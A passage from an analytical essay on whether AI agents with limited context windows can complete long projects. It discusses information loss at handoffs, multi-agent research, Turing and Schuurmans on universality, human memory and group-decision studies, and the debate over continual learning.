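Better summaries can solve only part of this problem, because the summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what later work will require. On the second day of the billing project, nobody was planning to tidy the tax-handling code a week later. An agent that has just implemented a rule correctly has good reason to think the details no longer matter.

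Summarising a record is much harder when the summariser doesn't know which facts will be needed. Suppose a record consists of 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, and a later agent will need one of them. A summary that guarantees the right answer, whichever fact is needed, has to be 1,000 bits long, as long as the record itself. With only 999 bits, there are fewer possible summaries than possible records, so at least two different records must produce the same summary. An agent reading that summary can't tell which record it came from, so if asked about a fact on which they differ, it will give the wrong answer for one of them.

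If the later agent can ask for what it needs, far less information has to be passed on. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 1,000 facts, and a yes-or-no answer takes one more. Real records are easier to compress than this example, since many of their facts follow from others or never matter again. But a summary written in advance has to cover every likely question, not just the one the later agent asks.

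*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss at a handoff in a chain of agents as the information about the next agent's task that was in the sender's context but is not in the message. This loss can be zero for the next agent but positive for a later one. The billing team's summary may have contained everything needed by the agent that built the refunds, but it lacked information needed by the agent that tidied the tax code.

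They also measured when summaries help by comparing teams with a single agent that followed the same plan but could see the whole history. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the worker that fetches an object only needs to know where it is. Teams did better with all three models tested, by 19.4 points with Qwen2.5-7B, 15.7 with GPT-4o-mini and 2.3 with Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest of the three. In WorkBench, a set of office tasks, later actions depend on exact identifiers and timestamps, and teams did worse with all three models, by between 0.5 and 8.6 points.

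The most striking result came from travel planning with constraints on the whole itinerary, where splitting the work raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 16.1 points and lowered Qwen3.5-27B's by 23.3. Yu and colleagues infer that stronger models can use a long, untidy history, so they gain less from a summary and lose more when it leaves something out. This suggests that handoffs could become relatively less attractive as models improve, at least for work that fits in one context window.

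The comparison favors the teams, because the single agent had to follow a plan designed for several workers. Working alone without the plan, Qwen3.5-27B solved 90.3% of the household tasks, compared with 89.5% for the team. Yu and colleagues also deleted the object's location and condition from the messages. The team's success rate fell only to 84.3%, presumably because the worker could still search the house.

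### Which tasks need little communication

How much agents must communicate depends on the task's structure. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) prove this for three kinds of problem in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, using an idealised transformer, the type of neural network behind most LLMs. They divide an input of length N equally among w agents and count the messages the agents need to reach the exact answer.

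| Task | Messages needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find one fact | A fixed number | Fixed |
| Track a changing state | Grows with w | About N/w + log w |
| Follow a chain of k facts | Grows with k | Grows with k |

Agents can easily divide the work of finding one fact in a text. Each agent receives the question and searches its own part of the text, and the one that finds the answer reports it. The number of messages stays the same however long the text is.

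Tracking a state means working out the result of a long series of changes, such as the moves in a game of chess. A simple case is deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. If the string is split among several agents, each can reduce its part to a single word, "odd" or "even", and others can combine these results in pairs. The one-word summary loses nothing needed for the answer, because there is an exact rule for what to keep. Using more agents produces the answer sooner but requires more messages.

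Following a chain of facts is the worst case for a team of agents. To answer "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", an agent must learn who the friend is before any agent can look up the boss. If different agents hold the two facts, each link in the chain requires another message. Adding agents lets the team hold more facts but, in the worst case, saves no time.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that one agent can imitate any such team using the same total computation, up to a constant factor. In their model, teams can therefore work faster and handle longer inputs, but they don't reduce the total work. If too many workers report to one manager, their reports can fill the manager's context and recreate the original bottleneck. The paper suggests combining the reports in stages.

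These results show that handoffs need not lose anything important, since the messages in all three tasks are short and the answers are exact. But the agents in these tasks know from the start what the question is and which rule determines what to pass on, while the billing team knew neither when it wrote its summary on the second day.

### Returning to the source

Tran and Kiela's theorem assumes that M replaces C. In most real projects, an agent can still reopen the original record. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) studies what changes when a coordinating agent receives short reports but can also reopen the records behind them.

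Two reports of the same length can leave their recipient with very different amounts of work. Suppose two people each have one free slot among 100, arranged as ten days of ten hours, and a coordinator has to find out whether it is the same slot. Each person can report either the day or the hour, which take the same amount of information to send. If both report the day, and the days match, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten checks. If one reports the day and the other the hour, only one slot fits both reports, and two checks are always enough.

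They also distinguish two ways a team can improve a decision. Thinking harder about the existing reports can bring an agent closer to the best decision those reports allow, but only new access to the sources can improve on that decision. If the billing team had reviewed its notes ten more times, it might have noticed the conflict between the notes and the code, but it could not have learned why the older rule was there. It would have learned that at once from the finance department's message.

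A pointer to the source can be much shorter than the information it leads to. A summary that says "tax rules: see finance's message of day two" uses about a dozen tokens, and it would have given the later agent a reason to look before deleting anything. It is harder for an agent to know when to look. In the model of Ao and colleagues, the coordinator can identify which cases its reports leave open and keep checking until one plan is right in all of them. But a summary that lists the tax code as finished doesn't mark anything as open.

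### A chain of ten handoffs

A simple calculation shows how much rereading can help. Suppose each handoff keeps a needed fact with probability 0.95, independently of the others. After ten handoffs, the fact survives with probability

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Now suppose that agents notice nine in ten of these losses and repair them from the original record before going on. The chance of an unrepaired loss at each handoff falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the fact survives ten handoffs with probability

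0.995^10 ≈ 0.95

These numbers are illustrative. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) claims that such decay is inevitable, but the paper also promotes Liu's own remedy for it.

Both probabilities still shrink exponentially as the chain gets longer. The billing project needed at least 99 compactions, and the fact would have a 0.6% chance of surviving them all without repair and a 61% chance with it. Having the agent that needs the fact look it up in the original is safer. If the lookup works 90% of the time, the agent has the fact at least 90% of the time, however many handoffs came before.

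Large projects depend on many such facts. If the work needs 20 of them, and each independently has a 95% chance of surviving, all 20 will survive only about 36% of the time. But losses, like errors, are unlikely to be independent. An agent that copies a list of requirements word for word at each handoff will keep the whole list or lose all of it, and a fact that gets onto the list on the first day may be safe for the rest of the project.

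The result depends most on how often agents notice that something is missing. If they notice one loss in ten, the chance that a fact survives ten handoffs rises only from 60% to 63%, even though the original record is always available.

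## The reply that humans also work through collaboration and time

People can hold only about four unfamiliar items in mind at once. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) reviewed decades of experiments and put the average limit at three to five chunks, well below the seven that George Miller published in 1956. A chunk is a group of items strongly linked in long-term memory. For example, someone who knows of the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS can remember the letters FBICBSIBMIRS as four chunks instead of twelve. Psychologists still disagree about the limit. Cowan lists seven rival views, including one that short-term memory is limited by time rather than by number of items.

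People also forget most of what they read, yet they design airliners and prove theorems that fill hundreds of pages, because they take notes, divide the work among specialists and found institutions that outlast their members. The reply to the sceptic is that people have the same limits as models. A person can attend to only a little at a time, and long work involves more than that, so people write summaries and brief their colleagues. The summaries leave out things that turn out to matter, and some of the mistakes people make spread. The sceptic's first four premises are all true of people, who still finish projects that last for decades, so those premises can't establish that a system must fail on work beyond a certain length. The sceptic needs to add a premise that is true of models and false of people.

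The same rules have to apply to humans and agents. A sceptic might answer that no individual designs an airliner, so the credit belongs to a company with archives and test rigs. But if general intelligence includes using notes and colleagues, agents may use files and other agents. If it excludes them, month-long work can't be a requirement for general intelligence, because a person with no notes couldn't do the billing project either. Hendrycks and colleagues would still count the agents' lack of lasting memory against them.

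### Turing's note of instructions

In 1936, when a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, Alan Turing wanted to define what such a person could work out by following rules. He assumed that the person had a very small memory and could take in only a few symbols at a glance. Two fifteen-digit numbers are too long to compare at a glance, so the person would go through them digit by digit, perhaps ticking them off in pencil.

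Turing then showed that the person does not need to remember the work. Infostory's *Alan Turing On Computable Numbers* (2013) quotes him saying that the person can "break off from his work, to go away and forget all about it", and resume later, as long as he leaves a note explaining how to carry out one step and write the next note. At any moment, the state of the calculation depends only on the current note and the symbols on the paper.

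A stranger could continue from the note just as easily, so every step of a calculation, however long, ends in a handoff that loses nothing. This is compatible with the data processing inequality because all earlier results are still on the paper, and the note only has to identify the next rule.

The method works because whoever writes the note can look up exactly what the next person will need in a complete rulebook, which the billing team didn't have.

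### What a small window can compute

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, gave a language model the role of Turing's clerk. A model that can read only a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs. If it also always gives the same output for the same input, it is mathematically a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine cannot solve some simple problems, such as checking whether the brackets match in a string of unlimited length. A Turing machine also has a finite controller, but it can read and write an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can carry out any algorithm, given the right program on its tape.

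Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory and used the pair to run a universal machine that has only 15 states and two tape symbols, 0 and 1. The memory holds one prompt for each state. The system repeats this cycle:

1. The harness fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape.
2. The model replies with a symbol to write, a direction to move and the name of the next prompt.
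3. A simple text-matching program carries out these instructions in the memory.

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state ignores the symbol, so the model has to handle only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans turned off the randomness in the model's output, tried all 29 and got the right reply each time. The rest of the proof is by induction. If the memory matches the machine's tape before a step and the model answers correctly, the memory matches the tape after the step. It therefore matches after any number of steps.

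Schuurmans left the model's weights unchanged and kept the text-matching programs too simple to be universal on their own. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) still describes the need for these programs as a weakness of the result, and argues that a language model can be universal without them.

So a small context window does not, in principle, put any computable task out of reach. But the memory has to be unlimited, and each move along the tape takes a full call to the model. At one call per second, a billion moves would take about 32 years. The model also has to be right every time. Schuurmans could guarantee that by testing 29 prompts, but a software project produces new prompts at almost every step, and nobody can test them all in advance. Even getting those 29 to work took some effort, because other models failed, the exact wording mattered, and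 Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow an instruction of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else".

The argument's biggest omission is the program. Universality means that a system can execute any algorithm it is given, but finding the right algorithm is most of what people mean by intelligence. In Schuurmans's construction, the model serves as a lookup table with 29 rows. An ordinary laptop with unlimited storage is universal in the same sense, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. If intelligent behaviour is computable, the result refutes the argument that a finite window alone makes general intelligence impossible, but it gives no reason to expect a model to finish the billing project.

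### What retelling does to a story

Experiments on people better illustrate what happens when the rulebook is incomplete. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the classic ones in his 1932 book *Remembering*. One person read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and wrote it down from memory. The next person read that version and wrote another, and so on. According to Save My Exams' *Key Study*, a set of revision notes for students, the later versions bore little resemblance to the original. Unfamiliar details disappeared, and participants dropped the idea that ghosts were fighting. Dallinger's *Bartlett (1932), drawings*, a page in the documentation for a software tool, adds that memories in such experiments take on features of the participants' own culture. The agent that merged two tax rules into one made a similar mistake by replacing something odd with something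 more normal.

Passing material from person to person causes much of the loss. *Bartlett revisited* compared people who recalled the same word list several times with chains of people who passed it on. The words in each list all related to a missing word, as "bed", "rest" and "dream" relate to "sleep". The number of correctly recalled words stayed constant when one person kept recalling a list, but fell markedly along a chain. False recall of the missing word was steady in both cases, so a growing share of what people passed along the chains had never been on the original list.

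One person's memory is also unreliable over longer periods. In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, Bergman and Roediger tested readers of the ghost story after 15 minutes and again after a week, then retested as many as they could reach after six months. The readers forgot parts of the story and distorted others.

How much a chain of retellings loses depends on the material and the audience. In *The serial reproduction of an urban myth*, the familiar tale of the vanishing hitchhiker survived five retellings better than the ghost story, and people recalled more for a strict audience than for a lenient one. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* found that retellings preserve how surprising a story is even when its facts change. A handoff could likewise leave the next worker with the right general impression but the wrong details.

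In all of these chains, people worked from memory and could not go back to the original. Engineers and scientists can usually reopen the drawing or the laboratory notebook, so a well-run project would lose less than the people in these experiments did. Even so, the experiments show that human handoffs lose enough information to support the reply.

### Groups that don't share what they know

Even people in the same room often fail to combine their information. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. In the full descriptions, candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while B and C each had four strengths and four weaknesses.

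In some groups, every member read the full descriptions. In others, each member read all four of A's weaknesses but only two of A's eight strengths, a different two for each person. Stasser and Titus left out some of B's and C's weaknesses in the same way, so that in one version most members would lean towards B, and in another they would split between B and C. The members of each group still had every fact between them, and the instructions warned them that the others might know things they did not.

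| What members read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial, leaning towards B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial, split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

If each member had listed the two strengths of A that they knew, the group would have seen all eight. Instead, discussion made the partly informed students slightly less likely to prefer A. Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. Suppose each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that all four know then has about a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7^4), compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the choice they already favour.

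Groups make worse decisions when members don't share what only they know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that only one member knew.

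Current agents combine private facts unreliably, as human committees do. This shared weakness helps the reply, because science and engineering have advanced even though committees have long made this mistake.

### Chains that improve

A chain of people can also end with something better than it started with. Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, ran ten chains of ten people who made paper aeroplanes, and another ten chains that built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. Each person watched others for five minutes and then had five minutes to build. A new person joined every two and a half minutes, so each person overlapped with only a few others in the chain.

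The first plane in each chain flew 226.5 cm on average, and the tenth flew 714.6 cm, more than three times as far. Average tower height rose from 33.5 cm to 53.3 cm, although the evidence for this gain is weaker. Designs within a chain also resembled one another more than designs from different chains, which suggests people were copying and adapting what they saw.

These chains differed from Bartlett's in two ways. The experimenters kept every plane and tower on display with its measurement written beside it, so later builders could inspect the originals. Each plane also had an objective test, the distance it flew, so a builder could drop a bad idea without knowing why it was bad. Caldwell later reported that builders did not need to watch earlier builders at work, according to Cognition and Culture's *Cumulative culture in the lab and chimpanzees*.

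But a builder can see everything that matters about a paper plane by looking at it, whereas the reason for the billing team's older tax rule was not visible in the code. The experiment also didn't compare the chain with one person building ten planes in a row, so it shows that a chain can improve its work, but not whether it does better than one person who keeps building.

### Hospital handoffs

Hospitals have tried to improve handoffs because junior doctors pass on their patients at every change of shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied the I-PASS method in children's units at nine hospitals (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

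They compared the six months before the change with the six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and harm from preventable errors fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Harm that better handoffs could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the hospitals had become safer for some other reason. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

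The study had no control group, and error rates did not clearly fall at three of the nine hospitals. The programme also combined the checklist with training, observation and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell which part helped most. Medical Xpress (2022) reported on a later study of 32 hospitals, including some for adults, and Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you* reports that adverse events fell by almost half.

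Better handoffs therefore seem to prevent real harm while taking little extra time. Developers could give agents the same kind of form. To write the contingency plans, the sender has to think about what the receiver might need to know later. Having the receiver read back the main points catches misunderstandings, but it can't reveal a fact the sender never mentioned.

### Ten minutes per programmer

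In the human experiment closest to a chain of agents, programmers worked in a relay. Ought, a research organisation, wanted to know whether people could solve hard problems in small pieces. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes how 103 volunteers worked on Project Euler problems, which require both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

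The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would often have been enough for one person. The time per problem varied widely, since only 25 of the problems had more than five players. On one problem, 41 players in a row worked for nearly seven hours without finding an error in a single line of code. On another, the answer was wrong by only one part in a hundred million.

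One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending all ten minutes reading it. Players made the fastest progress when someone had left them a self-contained job. For a problem about prime numbers, for example, a player could write a fast test for primes without understanding the rest. Over time, players started labeling their notes so that others could skip the irrelevant parts, and some used their turns just to tidy up.

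But more explanation is not always better. The post also mentions a study in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they experimented less.

The relay is a problem for the reply, because people usually failed when they had to work as agents do, with no memory of the project and only notes to go on. That suggests human success depends heavily on individuals who stay with a problem. But the players were inexperienced and the turns were extremely short. Goldhaber and Evans did not carefully compare the relay with solo work, and they draw no general conclusion about whether the approach can succeed.

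### How people and models differ

Comparing four chunks with a million tokens makes human memory look worse than it is. The British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory* explains that Cowan thinks of working memory as the ideas currently most active in long-term memory. A single chunk can therefore stand for years of experience. To an accountant, "the old rounding rule" is one chunk that brings back the contracts, the complaints and the reason for the exception.

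People also add to that store as they work. After three weeks on the billing project, an engineer would remember much of it without having written it down. A model knows a great deal from training, but unless it has continual learning, everything specific to the project has to fit in its context window or its notes. After each compaction, the agent is in the position of a brilliant new employee who knows the project only from its file.

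Colleagues share background that they never put into words. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups to identify a suspect from a set of clues. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When the critical clues were private, groups that included people who knew one another did better, because they pooled information while strangers tended to combine the opinions they already had. Copies of one model share far more general background than any group of friends, so short messages might convey more between them, but each copy still has to send the others what it learns during a task.

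People differ, so a second person may notice what the first one missed, while copies of a model tend to share blind spots. But differences of opinion are not enough. In the experiment by Stasser and Titus, groups split between B and C were no better at discovering A than groups that leaned towards B. The seven partly informed groups that chose A each had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

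Models have advantages too. The ten-page document that used up a programmer's whole turn would take a model seconds to read and would fill less than 1% of a million-token window. A harness can save everything an agent does, word for word, whereas Bartlett's participants had only their memories. In the student election, four agents could have pasted all 48 facts about the candidates into one file. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* suggests that models may also invent less when they retell a story.

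A developer can duplicate an agent along with its entire context, which no company can do with its best engineer. Ten copies can then begin their parts of a job with exactly the same information, but any mistake in that context is in all ten.

### Refuting an impossibility and predicting success

"Humans do it too" can mean two things, and one is much easier to defend than the other.

Human history is a counterexample to the claim that any system must fail at long projects if it has a small working memory and loses information when work is handed over. It refutes that claim even though people are very different from language models. A sceptic who still thinks such projects are impossible for models has to name something that people have and models can't acquire or replace, and defend that claim. The most obvious candidate is lasting learning.

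The comparison is much weaker as evidence that models will succeed. It depends on whether models are similar to people in the ways that make human collaboration work, and results from large agent projects are better evidence than any analogy. Other animals show that sharing human limits implies little about what a system can achieve. Chimpanzees live in groups and have had plenty of time, but they have not developed engineering. Many species learn from one another, but Caldwell and Millen note that building up knowledge over generations is extremely rare and may be unique to humans.

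Researchers disagree about which ability is missing. Some think it is imitation and teaching. If so, models are well placed, because they can copy a written method exactly and explain it to others. The biologist Kevin Laland proposes that it is the ability to judge which of two methods works better. If Laland is right, a team of agents will improve its work over time only where it can tell good work from bad. The paper plane builders could do that by throwing their planes, but the billing team could do it only for recent contracts.

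## The view that the missing piece is lasting learning

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argues that models are held back mainly because they don't learn on the job and so "don't get better over time the way a human would". He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These tasks are short and consist entirely of text, so errors have little room to compound and no work has to be handed over. Patel still rated the models five out of ten and kept hiring people.

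Patel's human editors became very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Patel could rewrite the model's instructions, but it began every session with the same abilities.

To show why better instructions aren't enough, Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who gives each student only one attempt. When a beginner makes her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, also a beginner, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker's music. He argues that no notes, however good, would let any of these students play well on the first try.

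Models do adapt within a session. When Patel wrote essays with one, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, and he replaced them with his own. Its suggestions then improved, but the model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Compacting a session into a summary also erased lessons. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

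Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the gap between people and models may be one of degree. He suspected that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. This resembles reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. He said models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but are improving at both. He also thought a little extra training would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but nobody had yet made such training an easy-to-use feature.

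### Patel's later forecasts

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel pointed out that AI companies were paying for exercises that teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argued that such exercises would be pointless if models would soon be able to learn on the job, and that if models wouldn't, AGI wasn't imminent. Patel also rejected the hope that automated AI researchers would figure out how to make models learn lastingly. He found it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on without success for most of a century. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

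By November 2026 he had accepted the idea he earlier rejected. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. He thinks AI research is similar, because it has many well-defined problems where a computer can measure success. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he predicts that automated researchers will make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

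He still thinks current models lack lasting learning. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he says, "but it can't be my video editor". He now expects models' other abilities to help ease this limit, which is a much weaker claim than saying LLMs can never reach general intelligence.

### A score of zero

Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck" on the way to AGI. They gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero on all three kinds of memory in this category. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) lists these as associative memory, worth 40% of the storage score, and meaningful and verbatim memory, worth 30% each.

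Because storage is only one of ten abilities, a model that was perfect at everything else would still score 90%. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions can be called generally intelligent. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, reflects this doubt better than an ordinary average. With nine abilities at 100% and one at 1%, the ordinary average is 90.1% and the geometric mean is 63.1%, which drops to zero if the last ability is at zero.

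Hendrycks and colleagues scored only those two models. Newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 still ran with fixed weights in the October 2026 experiments described below, although their harnesses can keep notes. They would get some credit on a test that counted those notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would object that searching saved notes only masks the missing memory. They suggest adding a small module that continually adjusts the model's weights based on experience.

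### Learning without changing the model

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of agents in simulated jobs, gives a compact notation for the ways an agent can learn. Let θ be the model's weights, s the notes and other records its harness keeps, and e its new experience. An update U produces new weights and new records:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

With fixed weights, θ′ = θ, so anything that lasts has to go into s.

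A model learns most quickly from the examples, corrections and results in its context window. For each token it reads, the model stores numbers in a key-value cache and can use them when it processes later tokens. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, stores 320 kilobytes in this cache per token. Training stored about 0.075 bits in the model's weights per token of training text, about 35 million times less. Dwarkesh Patel links the cache's greater storage per token to how much a model can learn from a few examples in its context window.

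Storing this detail also takes a lot of memory. At that rate, a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes for a single user, though newer methods can shrink the cache. The context window eventually fills, and accuracy falls before then. The next session normally starts without any of the earlier context.

An agent can carry lessons from one session to another by writing notes at the end of a job on what it thinks it learned. A skill file describes a procedure, sometimes with code, for a recurring task such as closing the monthly accounts. The harness puts the relevant file into the context window next time. Each file records the agent's interpretation of events, so a wrong conclusion can mislead every later session. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to make gems by combining ingredients. After one combination failed, it wrote itself a rule against many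 others, including one that would have worked. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) cites other studies of memories that become faulty as models keep updating them, and of skill files that cause failures.

Retrieval keeps more material but shows the model only part of it. The harness saves conversations, documents or past cases in a database, searches for entries relevant to the new task and copies them into the context window. Claude's memory of past chats depends on a separate database of this kind. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this approach to that of the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The records stay intact, but the search can miss the one that matters. If an agent on the billing project searched for "duplicate rounding code", it might not find a message about contracts signed before 2015.

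Agents might also learn how to manage their records. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes an inner loop that updates what the agent stores and an outer loop that changes how it stores and uses information, depending on how later tasks turn out.

### Updating the weights

Developers can also keep training a model after its release. The simplest method is to train it to predict transcripts of its own work, but Patel objects that nobody gets better at a job by memorising a record of every day. Reinforcement learning concentrates on what led to success, but it needs a way to score the result.

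On-policy self-distillation doesn't need a score. It has four steps:

1. A model works through a long session and learns from what is in its context window. With that context, it becomes the teacher.
2. The same model without the context, the student, attempts a task.
3. At each token, the training software compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference.

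The student gradually learns to behave as if it had the session in its context. But it can learn only what the teacher learned. If the student makes a mistake early in an attempt, the rest of the attempt builds on it, and the teacher's probabilities are no longer much help. In one proposed fix, the teacher rewrites the attempt from the error onwards.

One job rarely supplies enough data to keep training a model. The coding tool Cursor keeps training its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept, but it handles more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. Six months of work at one company produces far less data. Patel speculates that models could make up the difference by practising in simulations they build themselves. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, would probably beat a human novice at a new Atari game after two hours of play, because it plays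 dozens of imagined games for each real step. However, a finance department is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

New training can also damage old skills. A model's skills share the same weights, so a change that helps with one job may hurt another. A model trained intensively on the billing project might start rounding tax line by line for customers with different rules. Researchers reported this effect, now called catastrophic forgetting, in neural networks in 1989. Remedies include mixing old examples into the new training, discouraging changes to weights that matter for old skills, and training a small set of extra weights while leaving the originals unchanged.

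Researchers and commentators disagree about how well these remedies work. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, so he has a stake in being right. Transformer predicts that enough updates from users, even well-meaning ones, would make a model forget its initial training.

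Even if giving each user their own weights worked, it could be expensive. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its hardware fully only when it writes more than 2,400 answers at once, so a person with a private copy might need over a hundred times as much computing power per answer. A small personal module attached to shared weights could avoid much of this extra computation.

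### Do agents improve with experience?

A fair test needs tasks that a model hasn't already learned from its training data. Li and colleagues wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps a worker get promoted, while hard work doesn't. Agents with fixed weights played most games five times and the five hardest games ten times. The learning gain is the average score in the last two rounds minus the average in the first two, or three rounds at each end for the games played ten times.

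| What the agent kept between rounds | Kimi K3, average score | Kimi K3, gain | Claude Opus 5, average score | Claude Opus 5, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete histories | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Written reflections | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| An evolving prompt | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Procedures from successful rounds | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

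Without memory, the two models improved little or not at all. Every kind of record raised the average score, so a model with fixed weights can get better through experience. Complete histories worked best for Kimi K3. Li and colleagues explain that a summary can lock in a mistaken theory, while the full record lets the agent revise it. The results for Claude Opus 5 don't clearly support this explanation, since its average score was highest with an evolving prompt.

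Agents did better still with OpenCode, a harness that let them decide when to review earlier feedback or run calculations. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23.0 points and GPT-6 Astra gained 23.8, compared with 21.6 for the top-ranked human results. Li and colleagues emphasise that top humans reached a higher peak score, 84.3 against 80.1 for Opus 5.5, and tried more varied strategies. But they ranked the humans by peak score, and the average peak for the top three was 79.1, slightly below Opus 5.5's.

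These results count against the claim that models can't learn on the job at all. They are weaker evidence about Patel's editors, who had months to improve, because no agent played a game more than ten times. Knowing a rule wasn't always enough to succeed. In a game about a haunted inn, an agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests but didn't plan ahead, and a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. Agents also sometimes learned more slowly when the characters or layout changed between rounds, even though the rules stayed the same.

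*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments in the same job, and an agent has to pass one to unlock the next. Later assignments draw on the data, tools and user preferences from earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

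Those low scores could have causes other than poor learning. An agent that can't do the first assignment gets no credit for the other four, however much it would have learned from them. Feedback and a second attempt raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness, but some of that gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the feedback.

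### The case for long windows and good notes

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel in 2025 that continual learning is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He agrees that language models won't learn as people do but denies that they need to. He knew of nobody who had put all the relevant context for their job into a form that a model could easily read. Everything on Interconnects came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which some models' context windows could already hold. Lambert expects enough context and good retrieval to look indistinguishable from continual learning.

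Frequent new releases could have a similar effect. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* predicts steady improvements that will feel like continual learning to users, but says this is different from a model updating its weights after noticing its own failures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks the lack of human-style learning probably doesn't matter, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

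The numbers make this view plausible for work that consists of text. Suppose a person reads or thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day. A million-token window then holds 25 days of experience, and the first six months in a job come to about 7.3 million tokens, or just over seven windows. At Llama 3 70B's rate of memory use per token, the cache for those six months would take up about 2.3 terabytes.

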